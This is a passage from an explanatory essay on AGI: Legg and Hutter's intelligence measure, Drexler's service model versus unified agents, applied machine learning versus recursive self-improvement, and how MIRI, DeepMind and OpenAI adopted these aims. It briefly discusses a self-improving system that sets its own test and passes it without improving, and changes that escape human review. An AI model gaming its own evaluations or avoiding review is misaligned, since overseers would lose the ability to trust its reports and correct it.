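- **μ** is an environment, and **E** is the set of all environments that have computable rules and pay out no more than 1 in total reward.
- **V(π, μ)** is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, from 0 to 1.
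- **K(μ)** is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A trillion zeros in a row have low complexity, because a short program can print them. A trillion random digits almost certainly have high complexity.
- **2^(−K(μ))** is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

In words, the agent's universal intelligence, Υ, is its expected reward in every computable environment, added up with simpler environments counting for more.

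Since there are infinitely many environments, they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best. Most people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. The formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also fits the first four numbers, but gives 58 as the fifth. Intelligence tests count 10 as correct, and Legg and Hutter want a measure that also rewards agents, on average, for preferring the simple pattern.

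Legg and Hutter's measure gives specialised systems low scores. Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, would earn a high reward in the chess environment, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude learning program that records how much reward each action has brought and usually repeats the best one.

A toy example has three environments with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits, so their weights are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. One specialist earns the full reward of 1 in the first environment and nothing in the others, while another earns the full reward only in the third. A generalist earns 0.7 in all three. The last column shows the totals if the complexities were instead 1, 4 and 4 bits.

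| Agent | Rewards | Total with weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 | Total with weights 1/2, 1/16, 1/16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist in the first environment | 1, 0, 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Specialist in the third environment | 0, 0, 1 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Generalist | 0.7, 0.7, 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.44 |

The generalist scores higher than the first specialist with one set of weights and lower with the other, although the agents are the same. The first specialist scores higher whenever its environment has more than 70% of the total weight. The two specialists perform equally well in their own environments, but one scores far less because its environment takes longer to describe.

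This is a practical difficulty, because complexity depends on the programming language, or what Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. The choice of machine can reverse the ranking of two agents, although Legg and Hutter argue that it makes little difference. Any such machine can imitate any other using a fixed translation program, so switching machines adds at most the length of that program to any complexity. That addition is small relative to the complexity of a very complex environment, but even ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

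*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to relate intelligence to decisions in many environments, but goes further in its criticism by rejecting Occam's razor as a reason to give simpler environments more weight. One possible reason for rejecting it is that raising a child is very complex and matters to a great many people, while most very simple environments matter to nobody.

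Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, acknowledge in the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI* (2026) that an AI's average performance over all computable worlds may not measure how useful it is in ours. They suggest one could count only tasks of present or future human interest, though somebody would have to decide which those are. Hutter's theoretical agent AIXI, which they also describe, has the highest possible universal intelligence, but it may still lose to a more specialised program on a particular set of tests. It is certain to win only once the set is broad enough.

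Nobody can calculate AIXI's behaviour or any agent's exact universal intelligence score, because no program can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (Legg and Veness, 2011) therefore presents a practical test that estimates the score.

The measure ignores what is inside the agent, which is its most important feature for the dispute about unity. Suppose that a system contains three specialists, each perfect in one of the toy environments, and a dispatcher that chooses which one acts. If the dispatcher always chooses correctly, the system scores 0.875 with the original weights, compared with the generalist's 0.61. If the dispatcher is right 80% of the time and the wrong specialist scores nothing, the system still scores 0.70. It falls behind the generalist only when the dispatcher is right less than 70% of the time. Legg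 and Hutter's measure is therefore a reason to want generality, but not necessarily in a single mind.

### The argument from specialisation

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for proposing "smart contracts", thinks the idea of an all-purpose intelligence conflicts with how a modern economy works. People became rich by dividing labour ever more finely. Computers, he argues, have taken over human abilities in the same piecemeal way, beginning with arithmetic and going on to logic, accounting and typesetting. Each of these had its own period of very fast growth, while intelligence in general did not. He expects AI to continue like this, and thinks that specialised machines would easily beat a general intelligence in the marketplace, even if such a thing existed. (He doubts that it does, or that human beings have it, and many researchers share his doubt that the term is clear enough to name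 a goal.)

Szabo is right that no general mind will ever add numbers as efficiently as a circuit that does nothing else. But a general intelligence can use such a circuit, just as an accountant uses a spreadsheet.

The comparison with the economy also supports him less than it first appears to. People specialise partly because it takes years to train a surgeon and each surgeon can be in only one place. Once software has learned something, its owners can copy it and run it in many places at once. Human specialists also have general intelligence. A surgeon could have become a lawyer, but a machine that can only do one task could not have learned another profession.

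### Drexler's comprehensive AI services

Drexler's report has a more detailed account of how specialised systems could add up to general ability. He was already well known for his work on nanotechnology, where, as Ngo notes, he had come to favour precise manufacturing over machines that copy themselves. His model of AI, "comprehensive AI services", similarly replaces a self-improving machine with something more like an industry. It works as follows:

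1. Developers build services, each of which does a limited task with limited resources. A translation service takes in a text, returns a translation and is then finished.
2. They combine services into larger ones. A self-driving car that takes spoken instructions needs vision, planning and speech recognition.
3. AI gradually takes over the tasks of AI development, such as interpreting what a customer wants, suggesting a design, testing it and monitoring it in use. These are services too.
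4. Better development services produce better services of every kind, including development services.
5. When a request arrives that no existing service can handle, the development services make a new one.

Step 3 rests on an argument much like Good's. If AI can eventually automate every human task, and the remaining tasks in AI research are human tasks, then AI can eventually automate those as well. The argument depends almost entirely on the first premise, which Drexler states as a hypothesis. He expected basic innovations to depend on human insight for some time, but thought that automating even the routine parts of research could speed it up a great deal.

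Step 4 is recursive self-improvement in the broad sense, although no program has to rewrite itself. One stable system builds another, and people can test the new one before releasing it. Drexler accepts this kind of self-improvement but rejects the idea that it has to happen inside a single mind.

The last step is to turn a set of services into something general, and Drexler describes a way to do it. A neural network can represent a task as a long list of numbers, which works like a position on a map with many dimensions. Similar tasks get nearby positions. Each service covers a region of this map, and broader services cover larger regions. Each request goes to the closest service.

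Suppose a hospital wants software to read a new type of scan. A system might match the request to the closest existing service, perhaps one that reads X-rays, and adapt that service with a little further training. If no service is close enough, the request goes to a slower system that trains new ones. A third system, slower still and needing more resources, could search for entirely new designs. Drexler says this kind of matching already works on a large scale, citing the online retailer Alibaba, which uses it to recommend products from a catalogue of billions.

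If this worked well enough, a customer might not be able to tell the collection from a single general intelligence. Drexler sees little reason to build the single one, because people value AI for what it does and no particular job requires every ability. A translation service, for example, doesn't need to be able to develop AI. Separate systems can also compete and check each other's work. But he expects someone to build a self-modifying general agent unless others actively prevent it, since so many people want to, and he concedes that the services he proposes would make building one easier.

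Alexander explains the model with an analogy. Evolution had to fit running, lifting and fighting into one human body, but engineers could build a car, a crane and a gun as separate machines, each far better than the body at its own job. The analogy works if intellectual jobs have as little in common as these physical ones, but people who favour unity believe that most intellectual jobs need the same kind of reasoning, in which case it fails.

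### Would one agent be more efficient?

Ngo's main objection is that making each service more powerful makes it harder to ensure that it is safe, but less powerful services are harder to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

Ngo's evidence against relying on Drexler's specialised services comes from how developers train neural networks. They can divide a task into parts, design each part and specify what passes between them, or they can train the whole system at once to produce the right final result, which is known as end-to-end training. By 2019, end-to-end training was already doing better on fairly simple tasks. Ngo thinks this is because people don't understand thinking well enough to choose the best divisions. Drexler's services may therefore be at a permanent disadvantage, since they have to perform tasks that people can identify. Ngo adds that if any piece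 of useful computation counted as a service, each lobe of a human brain would be one.

He also asks what would coordinate the services. Combining them to do an unfamiliar job requires a broad understanding of the world and the ability to follow a complicated plan for a long time. A system with those abilities looks much like the general agent that Drexler wanted to do without. In the toy example, the dispatcher is the coordinator, and it has to be good enough to make the specialists worth having. Ngo guesses that Drexler would divide the coordinator into services as well, which would raise the same question of how well they work together.

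In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen makes the related argument that AI systems that act for themselves will be better at acting than systems that only advise people, and will therefore have an economic advantage. This supports building autonomous systems more than it supports building a single general one. A trading program can act for itself while knowing only about prices, and a system with broad knowledge may only answer questions. Drexler's critics often have in mind a system that is both general and autonomous, but evidence for one of these properties is not necessarily evidence for the other.

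In response to the efficiency argument, Drexler says that a unified agent only looks simpler than separate services because its complexity is hidden. It would still need to do everything the services do and have some way to coordinate its abilities. Developers could presumably use the same method to connect separate services.

He also thinks that most fields have little need to draw on one another from day to day. Merging organic chemistry, financial management and customer relations would bring little benefit, and the person who manages a chemical company needs only a small part of each. Even within one system, labour tends to divide. In a translation system he cites, one component sends each fragment of a sentence to a few small networks, chosen from thousands. The networks all had the same design, but they came to specialise in different aspects of language during training.

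The first part of this answer counts against the view that unity by itself provides abilities. It doesn't settle which approach takes more resources, since the same abilities may work better together if they developed together. In the translation system, for example, the small networks specialised because developers trained them as parts of one model, without assigning their specialities. The system could therefore support Ngo's argument equally well.

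The disagreement is also partly about words. Drexler says that general agents would be useful but also "fall within the scope" of comprehensive services. If a general agent counts as a service, no evidence could show that services are not enough. His more interesting claim, which evidence could refute, is that fairly narrow systems working together will match or beat broad ones.

### Collectives of general agents

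Besides one general intelligence or many specialised systems, there could be many general intelligences working together. Genewein and colleagues treat this as one of four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, along with more computing power and data, new methods, and recursive improvement. By their standard, a superintelligence would have to reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spent ten years on a single problem with the technology of 2010. An organisation of AIs might meet this standard even if none of its members did, much as a research institute can solve problems too big for any one scientist.

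AIs might form unusually good organisations. Their owners can copy them exactly, memories included, so a new member already knows what the old ones have learned. Communication could also be much easier, because an AI chief executive could talk to every employee instead of relying on layers of managers as a human one does. Alternatively, the agents could trade in a market, where prices and auctions direct the work and no one is in charge.

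Genewein and colleagues distinguish two ways in which a group can do better than its members. The first is working in parallel. Ten copies of a model can search different parts of a large program for a bug and finish much sooner than one copy could, even though no copy has information the others lack. The second is specialisation, where members with different abilities can do things together that the same number of identical members could not.

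Specialisation might even lead to a form of recursive self-improvement, called "cooperative". Specialists use fewer resources to do the same work. The resources they save support more agents, a larger group has room for narrower specialists, and these save still more resources. Human societies developed partly in this way. Einstein, for example, could not have worked out general relativity if he had also had to grow or hunt his own food. Simply adding more agents may not have the same effect, because coordinating them takes more resources and the savings may not keep up.

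Teams of AI agents were common by 2026, and they provide some evidence on whether to aim for one general system or many specialised ones. Genewein and colleagues report that specialisation in these teams is often superficial. A typical specialist is a general model instructed to do a particular job, such as writing code or looking for mistakes in code that another copy wrote. The gains often come from agents working in parallel.

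This seems to count against Szabo's prediction and the narrower version of Drexler's. In 2019, Drexler found it hard to imagine what it would mean for a single system to generalise across the whole range of human knowledge. Alexander saw no reason to write one AI that both translated languages and played Go. A few years later, companies were selling single models that could translate, write software and discuss contract law, and translation was just one of the skills they learned from general training. A team made up of copies of such a model depends on unified general intelligence, or at least on the closest thing to it that anyone has built.

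Drexler was right about other things. Developers still mostly train a model, fix its weights and then release it, so development remains separate from use. General models also pass tasks to specialised software, such as programs that run code or simulate physical systems, when a task needs more precision than they can provide. AlphaFold is superhuman at predicting the shapes of proteins but has no use outside that field. A general model can use such a system without containing it.

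The success of these teams does not show that copies of a general model are better than real specialists. A fair test would give the same unfamiliar problems and the same total computing power to two teams, one of copies of a general model and one of models with different training. Genewein and colleagues consider it an open question how far a group of near-identical models can outperform the sum of its members. But even a team of specialists would need something to divide up an unfamiliar problem, and in today's teams a general model usually does this, as one would expect from Ngo's argument about coordination.

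## How do these aims differ from the targets of applied machine learning?

Applied machine learning means building systems that learn from data to do a specified task, such as finding tumours in scans, and judging them by a specified numerical measure. The task and the measure normally stay fixed during the work. Most people who build these systems never have to choose between one general mind and a team of specialists.

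### What an applied project optimises

Suppose a hospital has n scans, and doctors have labelled each one "tumour" or "no tumour". Training a classifier means searching for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the program, that give the smallest average error on these examples:

θ* = the θ that minimises (1/n) × Σ ℓ(f_θ(xᵢ), yᵢ), summed over i = 1, …, n

The symbols mean the following:

- **xᵢ** is the i-th scan, and **yᵢ** is the doctors' label for it.
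- **θ** is the full set of parameters, and **θ\*** is the best set.
- **f_θ** is the classifier with those parameters, so f_θ(xᵢ) is its answer for scan i.
- **ℓ** is the loss, a rule for how bad an answer is. The simplest rule gives 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one.
- **(1/n) × Σ** adds up the losses and divides by the number of scans.

With the simplest loss, a classifier that gets 80 scans wrong out of 1,000 has an average error of 8%.

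The choice of loss can determine which classifier is better. Suppose that on the same 1,000 cases, one classifier misses 20 tumours and raises 60 false alarms, while another misses 40 tumours and raises 30 false alarms. The second makes fewer mistakes, 70 rather than 80. But if the hospital counts a missed tumour as ten times as bad as a false alarm, the first has an average loss of 0.26 and the second 0.43. Someone has to choose that weighting before training starts, because training can't determine it.

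A program could also get a low error by memorising the scans, so developers test it on others that they have held back. As Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) explain in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, the score on these is an estimate of the expected error:

R(f) = E[ℓ(f(X), Y)]

Here X is a new scan drawn at random from the same source, Y is its correct label, and E is the average over all such scans. The estimate is reliable if the held-back scans were not used to make the classifier, are independent samples from one unchanging source, and are numerous enough. With 1,000 scans, an error of 8% has a margin of about 1.7 percentage points either way, so a fall from 10% to 8% could be partly luck. With 10,000, the margin is about half a point. The hospital could not use even a perfect estimate to predict how the classifier will do on a different make of scanner, let alone on a different disease.

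### Where recursion begins

Training is already a loop. At each step, a program works out which small changes to the parameters would reduce the average error, makes them and starts again. If m is the classifier, P is the procedure that improves it and t counts the rounds, then

m_{t+1} = P(m_t)

P has no subscript because it is the same in every round, which makes this weak self-improvement in Yudkowsky's sense. In RSI, the procedure is one of the things that improve:

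(m_{t+1}, P_{t+1}) = P_t(m_t, P_t)

The procedure in round t now produces both a new classifier and a new procedure, which is used in round t + 1. If the procedure never changes, this reduces to the first equation. In Good's argument, the machine is both the product and the designer. If we call the machine A, the recurrence becomes A_{t+1} = A_t(A_t), which means that each machine works on its own design. The equations don't specify whether each new procedure is better than the last, or by how much, so they don't imply an intelligence explosion.

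The hospital's classifier could develop in three stages:

1. **A better classifier.** Engineers collect more scans and adjust the training, and the error falls from 10% to 8%. The engineers may have learned something, but the classifier has not become any better at designing classifiers.
2. **An automated search.** The engineers write a program that trains 100 different classifiers a week and keeps the best. It finds one with an error of 7%. Much of the development is now automatic, but next week the program will search in exactly the same way, whatever it found this week.
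3. **A research agent.** An agent, an AI system that takes a series of actions to reach a goal, now runs the search. In its first week it discovers that it can recognise most bad candidates after a tenth of their training. If it drops 19 out of 20 at that point, the same computing power will cover almost 700 candidates in the second week. With so many more results to study, it may find an even better way to search in the third.

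Recursion begins at stage three, when the agent uses what it learned in one search to improve the next. If the agent found a classifier with a lower error, such as 5%, but learned nothing about searching, it would still be at stage two.

Chen, Wang and Qu (2026) set a stricter standard in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*. They call improvement against a fixed, external test "bounded self-refinement". Their "open-ended" RSI also changes "the criteria or machinery of improvement itself", with nothing fixed outside the system to check it against. By this standard, the research agent is still bounded as long as the hospital's held-back scans decide which classifier is best. The stricter definition describes a more worrying case, because a system that sets its own test can pass it without getting better. The broader definition is more useful for asking whether progress will speed up, since that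 could happen with a fixed test too.

They also separate the question of who checks the improvements from whether the work is recursive. A person might review every change the research agent makes, review only the results, or review neither. The agent's work could be recursive in all three cases, but only the last comes close to autonomous recursive self-improvement.

### The assumptions compared

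| | Applied machine learning | Recursive self-improvement | Unified general intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope of the task | One task, or a few, chosen in advance | Making better AI systems | Most intellectual tasks, including ones nobody has listed |
| How success is measured | Average error on held-back examples | Whether each system is better at making the next | Ability across many fields, with no agreed test |
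| Who makes the improvements | Engineers, using tools they chose | AI, with less and less human help | Engineers, AI or both |
| Expected pace | Usually steady, then slower as the error nears its minimum | Possibly faster and faster, though it could stall | No particular pace |
| What counts as finished | The system is good enough to use | No natural end before some limit stops it | Human-level breadth, on a definition yet to be settled |
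| What a failure costs | Mistakes in one job, such as missed tumours | Flaws that may carry over into every later system | Mistakes or misuse in many fields at once |

Applied researchers can finish a problem. Programs now correctly identify about 99.87% of the handwritten digits in the MNIST dataset, and Freiesleben and Zezulka note that researchers consider the problem essentially solved. It is much harder to say when someone has finished building a general intelligence. In *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research*, Blili-Hamelin, Graziul and colleagues (2025) list eight things researchers have meant by "generality", including the variety of tasks a system performs and its performance on tasks that were not in its training. They warn of "generality debt", which builds up when developers rely on a tool's flexibility to put off deciding what it is for.

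A precise target, such as a benchmark score, is easier to hit than a vague one, but it isn't necessarily better. The same critics think that chasing top scores on popular benchmarks also lacks a good justification, because the scores are often a poor guide to how a model performs in real use.

### Why the field turned to narrow problems

In *Eye on the Prize*, the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson (1995) recalled that AI's main early goal was a program with the general problem-solving abilities of a human. The emphasis then moved to what he called "performance programs", which were highly competent in one limited area.

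AI researchers turned to narrower programs partly because the general problems were far harder than people had expected. In 1966, Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert set a group of students to build "a significant portion of a visual system" in a single summer. Narrow programs were also easier to sell. In the 1980s, companies took up "expert systems" for jobs such as medical diagnosis and mineral prospecting. *The Manifest Destiny of Artificial Intelligence*, in American Scientist, recounts how this boom gave way to a long slump called the AI winter.

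Funders wanted to know what their money was achieving, and according to Freiesleben and Zezulka, the US military research agency DARPA adopted the Common Task Framework in the late 1980s to find out. *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (2021) traces the framework to work that Frederick Jelinek, a speech-recognition researcher at IBM, began in the mid-1980s. Under the framework, an organiser publishes labelled examples, teams compete to predict the labels, and a referee scores their programs on examples the teams have not seen.

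This made research much easier to organise. Newcomers knew what to work on, and, as *More than Marketing?* (2024) describes, researchers no longer had to wait for an occasional formal evaluation. They could try a small change, measure the result and keep whatever helped. After David Aha, a graduate student, put a collection of datasets online, academics could compare their learning programs in the same way. According to *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), shared datasets became the core of applied machine learning for decades, and an image-recognition contest held from 2010 to 2017 showed the power of deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers.

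Benchmarking also discouraged unusual ideas. If researchers must beat the top score to publish in the best places, "the safest research choice becomes incrementally advancing proven methods, not innovating new ones", as Koch and Peterson write in a passage quoted in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025). They partly blame benchmarks for the decline of several other approaches after deep learning took off around 2014, because deep learning's scores rise reliably with more computing power.

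John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, wrote in *From Here to Human-Level AI* that slow progress and the demand for applications had led many people to "mistakenly redefine AI" by leaving humans to decide what matters in a problem, which a human-level program would have to do itself. For example, an astronomer who calculates a comet's path from gravity alone has decided to ignore the gas escaping from it. If the gas turns out to be important, a person has to make a new theory. McCarthy called this a bounded situation and thought that almost all AI programs worked only in such situations.

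He contrasted it with marking an exam question that asks how to use a barometer to find the height of a building. The expected answer uses the difference in air pressure between the top and the bottom. But a student could drop the barometer from the roof and time its fall, compare its shadow with the building's, or offer it to the janitor in exchange for being told the height. Nobody could list in advance all the facts an examiner might need. In an abstract for a 1998 lecture, McCarthy added that the narrower definitions of AI held back progress, especially among students who took them seriously.

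Nilsson compared the field to a mountaineering expedition. In *Routes to the Summit*, some climbers give up on the summit because they think it nobler to help people along the way. Later, their equipment becomes so useful that more of them leave for "green valleys" to work on problems in biology, business and defence. He also thought that reputation played a part. In a passage that Ciro Santilli quotes on a personal website, Nilsson described colleagues who did not want to risk the respectability that AI had finally won. Minsky and Patrick Winston, a former director of MIT's AI laboratory, made similar complaints at a symposium there. "What went wrong went wrong in the '80s," Winston said, according to Big Think's *Is Artificial Intelligence a Failure?*

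Not everyone agrees that the field lost its ambition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks (2018) thinks that human-level intelligence attracted most researchers to AI throughout its first sixty years, and that they failed to reach it because it is very hard. Pat Hayes and Ken Ford doubted that the goal was worth pursuing. Nilsson (2010), in *The Quest for Artificial Intelligence*, reports their view that "human cognition is not in short supply", since there are plenty of people and a proven way of making more. Nilsson replied that employers would always want something cheaper than people, and that scientists would always want to model the brain.

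The founders were right that researchers can keep improving at narrow problems without asking how to build a general mind, but their own methods did not build one either. McCarthy thought the best results so far had come from mathematical logic, and he expected to extend it to common sense. Deep learning did eventually produce broadly capable systems, but researchers demonstrated its value on the kind of narrow contest that the founders complained about.

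### How AGI got its name

In about 2002, Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book about AI with broad abilities at or above the human level. Its working title was "Real AI", but Goertzel told MIRI in *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field* (2013) that he knew this was too edgy, because narrow AI is real AI too. He emailed friends for ideas, and Shane Legg, who had worked for him, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out under that name in the mid-2000s. Goertzel later learned that another researcher, Mark Gubrud, had used the phrase in a 1997 article about future technologies.

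In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel also explains why the editors did not use "strong AI", the term Kurzweil preferred. It implied that everyone else's AI was weak, which seemed needlessly insulting given how well Deep Blue played chess. Philosophers also used the term already, for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. Goertzel was not entirely happy with "general" either, since every real intelligence will be better at some problems than at others.

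*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) describes AGI research as a return to the ambition of AI's early years, after the field had "largely settled" for narrow systems. Its example of a narrow system is Watson, the IBM program that beat two champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. Engineers would have had to reprogram much of Watson to use it for insurance or call-centre work, which the paper compares to needing brain surgery before each new kind of task. One of the paper's requirements for an AGI is therefore that it can take on new tasks without reprogramming.

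The people who revived the goal overlapped with the Singularitarians. By the time Nilsson wrote his history, Goertzel was director of research at Yudkowsky's Singularity Institute.

### A complaint from machine learning

Many people in machine learning thought that this revival drew attention away from more urgent problems. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, argued this in 2016 in *Future of AI 5*. He called believers in the singularity "Singularians" and described their view as "science expressing itself as religion". He compared the singularity to the day of judgement, eternal life as an uploaded mind to heaven, and death by killer robot to hell.

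Lawrence's more serious objection was that these people had great authority and said almost nothing about data. AI systems learn from data, much of it about people, and he saw privacy as the main protection against them. He expected ordinary algorithms to restrict people's freedom long before any general intelligence tried to dominate them. His example was DeepMind, an AI company whose purchase by Google had prompted many warnings about the end of the world. Its first misstep, which he considered minor, was not being open about its agreement with the Royal Free, a London hospital, over the data of 1.6 million patients, whom the clinicians had not consulted. Lawrence knew people at DeepMind and thought they had good intentions but had been naive.

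The comparison with religion proves little, because a belief can resemble a religious one and still be true. Lawrence's judgement that AI was a long way from human intelligence also now looks wrong, but he was right about the importance of data. Yudkowsky's and Schmidhuber's designs include little about where a system's training data should come from or who should control it, yet today's most general systems depend on huge amounts of data. People can worry about both a future superintelligence and hospital records, but public attention is limited, and Lawrence thought the first concern was crowding out the second.

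### Where the contrast has weakened

The broadest systems now come from an objective with the same form as the hospital's. To train a large language model, developers first take a large amount of text and let xᵢ be a passage and yᵢ the word, or piece of a word, that comes next. The loss is −log p, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct continuation. Measured in bits, the loss is 1 when p is 1/2 and 3 when p is 1/8. The task is narrow and the measure is fixed, but a system that has learned some chemistry can more easily predict the next word of a chemistry textbook, and knowledge of the subject helps in the same way with court judgments and computer programs. Developers then train the model further to follow instructions and solve problems.

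A model trained this way can mark answers to McCarthy's barometer question, although nobody told it which facts would be relevant. In 1995, Nilsson predicted that AI was about to return to general, humanlike programs that would use specialised ones as tools, and this has largely come true.

The commercial contrast has weakened too. Several leading AI companies say they are racing toward AGI, a term that some computer scientists avoid because they consider it undefined and unmeasurable (Fortune, 2026). But these companies fund much of their research by selling chatbots, coding assistants and access to their models, which customers judge by how well they do particular jobs. The habits of applied research also persist inside the laboratories. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that modern deep learning puts reliable performance ahead of clear concepts and scientific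 understanding. Even research on self-improvement mostly follows the applied pattern. Chen and colleagues surveyed 1,250 papers and found that nearly all study improvement against a fixed test, with people still checking the results.

One remaining difference is that a high test score leaves more room for doubt about a general intelligence than about an applied system. The hospital can estimate its classifier's expected error because new scans come from the same source as the old ones, but the tasks a general intelligence might face have no single source. RSI makes this worse if a system uses the same test to choose each new version of itself. The test is then no longer independent of how the system was made, and scores may rise faster than ability.

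The two recurrences also remain different. A language model that learns law and chemistry during training does not change the training procedure. But a company that sells a coding assistant and also uses it to build a better one is doing both applied machine learning and, in the broad sense, recursive self-improvement. The hospital can stop once it decides that an error of 8% is good enough, but the company's aim includes no stopping point, so its managers would have to choose one.

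## How did leading AI companies come to adopt these aims?

In July 2000, Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small nonprofit whose official purpose was self-improving AI, with Brian and Sabine Atkins, who funded it. People connected to the institute later helped DeepMind find its first investor, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has credited Yudkowsky with a part in that company's creation. Both companies aimed at general intelligence from early on, but OpenAI did not set public targets for automating its own research until 2025, by which time the institute was campaigning for such work to stop.

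### The Singularity Institute

Yudkowsky had proposed an institute of this kind in *The Plan to Singularity*. He wanted to build a superintelligence quickly, before anyone could fight a war with nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). He didn't think a small team could write a seed AI alone, so volunteers around the world would develop the core design as open-source software. Businesses would use early versions to find bugs and make programming cheaper, and the profits would give companies a reason to improve the AI further. The institute would start with one or two full-time developers, and he hoped Silicon Valley millionaires would eventually pay for more.

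He dropped most of this within months of founding the institute. Progress on his design had persuaded him that a private team might need far fewer resources than he had thought. If so, nobody had to create an AI industry. In a 2001 announcement that appears in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute receives tax-exempt status*, he said the institute's long-term purpose was to "directly implement the Singularity" by designing and teaching a seed AI. That summer the institute began work on Flare, a programming language for the project. It cancelled Flare in 2003.

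American nonprofits have to state their main purpose on their tax forms. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* collects the institute's answers:

| First used | Purpose on the tax form |
|---|---|
| 2000 | "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence" |
| 2007 | Develop "safe, stable and self-modifying" AGI, and foster a community of researchers |
| 2010 | Develop the theory and details of safe self-improving AI, and improve humanity's chances of surviving future technology |
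| 2013 | Ensure that smarter-than-human intelligence "has a positive impact", through research and advice, and build one "as necessary" |

The word "Friendly" in the first entry doesn't quite match the institute's later account of itself. In a January 2024 strategy update, the institute, now called MIRI, said that its original goal was simply to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI, and that it turned to alignment around 2003. The most likely explanation is that Yudkowsky changed his mind gradually, and that somebody filled in the first form after he had started to worry about whether a superintelligence would be benevolent.

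The Singularity Institute still aimed to build the machine when it first turned to safety. Nova (2004), in *The Singularity Institute*, quoted the institute describing itself as "devoted solely to creating the Singularity". In 2007 the institute made Goertzel its director of research, and the next year it gave a grant to help start OpenCog. Goertzel stepped down in 2010, after the institute lost interest in OpenCog.

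In January 2013 the Singularity Institute renamed itself the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It put less effort into publicity and more into the mathematics of Friendly AI, including the Löbian obstacle. Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, said that a more practical research programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed" by the end of 2020. During 2023 the leadership gave up hope that alignment research would succeed in time and turned to persuading governments to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. MIRI (2024) called an extinction-level catastrophe "extremely likely" unless governments acted together to suspend the most advanced research. MIRI now says on its website that the only reasonable response is to stop AI development altogether until someone has solved alignment.

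MIRI still holds the Singularitarian view that superintelligence is desirable if people guide it well, but it thinks nobody currently knows how to do that. In a footnote to the 2024 update, MIRI wrote that it would be an "enormous tragedy" if humanity never developed superintelligence.

### The Summits and DeepMind

The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005 and soon found a millionaire backer, as Yudkowsky had hoped. Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, agreed that winter to match donations up to $100,000, and he joined the institute's board of advisers in February 2006. The first Singularity Summit took place at Stanford University that May. The institute ran the conference every year until 2012, then sold it.

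Demis Hassabis went to one of the Summits to look for money to start a company that would build general AI. He met Thiel there, according to LittleSis, a database of connections between powerful people. Hassabis had spent a year preparing for the conversation. He knew that Thiel loved chess, so he talked about why a bishop and a knight are worth the same but have different strengths. Business Insider, citing The New York Times, reported that Thiel agreed to see him the next day with his co-founders, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman, and eventually invested about $2.25 million. It was DeepMind's first significant investment. According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, Yudkowsky helped introduce the founders to their first funder.

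Another of the institute's donors, the Skype developer Jaan Tallinn, also invested in DeepMind. In a comment on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, he pointed out that he had missed the first round of investment and ended up with only about 1% of the company. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* lists both Tallinn and Thiel's foundation among its funders.

This is good evidence that Yudkowsky's circle helped DeepMind get started, but much weaker evidence that DeepMind took its aims from him. Hassabis had his plan before he met Thiel, and Legg already had his formal measure of general intelligence. According to the website Neuron Makers, the company's mission was to "solve intelligence, and then use that to solve everything else". That is a direct commitment to general intelligence, but it includes nothing about a machine that improves itself.

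Some people at Anthropic also knew the institute's arguments long before they worked there. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky, then at the charity evaluator GiveWell and later at Anthropic, discussed the institute's work at length with Tallinn. According to the same timeline of MIRI's history, Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, was on the first phone call. The discussion did not persuade GiveWell, and in 2012 Karnofsky published his reasons for not recommending the institute to donors. In 2026 he was among those who gave feedback on Anthropic's essay about RSI.

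Some resemblances are probably coincidences. AI companies use coding assistants both as products and as research tools, much as *The Plan to Singularity* proposed. But Yudkowsky abandoned that plan in 2000, and coding assistants have such an obvious market that a company wouldn't need it to think of them.

### OpenAI and its charter

Altman told Bloomberg that it was "impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014", and that people were afraid to talk to him because he wanted to work on it. In Fortune's (2025) retelling, Altman kept hearing about Ilya Sutskever, who had helped create the image-recognition program AlexNet, and "stalked" him at a conference. Sutskever became OpenAI's chief scientist.

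The Spectator reports that Altman has also called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. Altman helped make that decision, so his remark is the most direct evidence of Yudkowsky's influence on any of the companies. It is unclear from this remark whether Yudkowsky made him hopeful about AGI, frightened of it or both.

OpenAI also began as a response to a rival. Google bought DeepMind in January 2014. According to Fortune, the purchase scared Elon Musk so much that he decided to launch a competitor with Altman. Musk had tried to buy DeepMind himself. A LessWrong review of Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine* says Hassabis preferred Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

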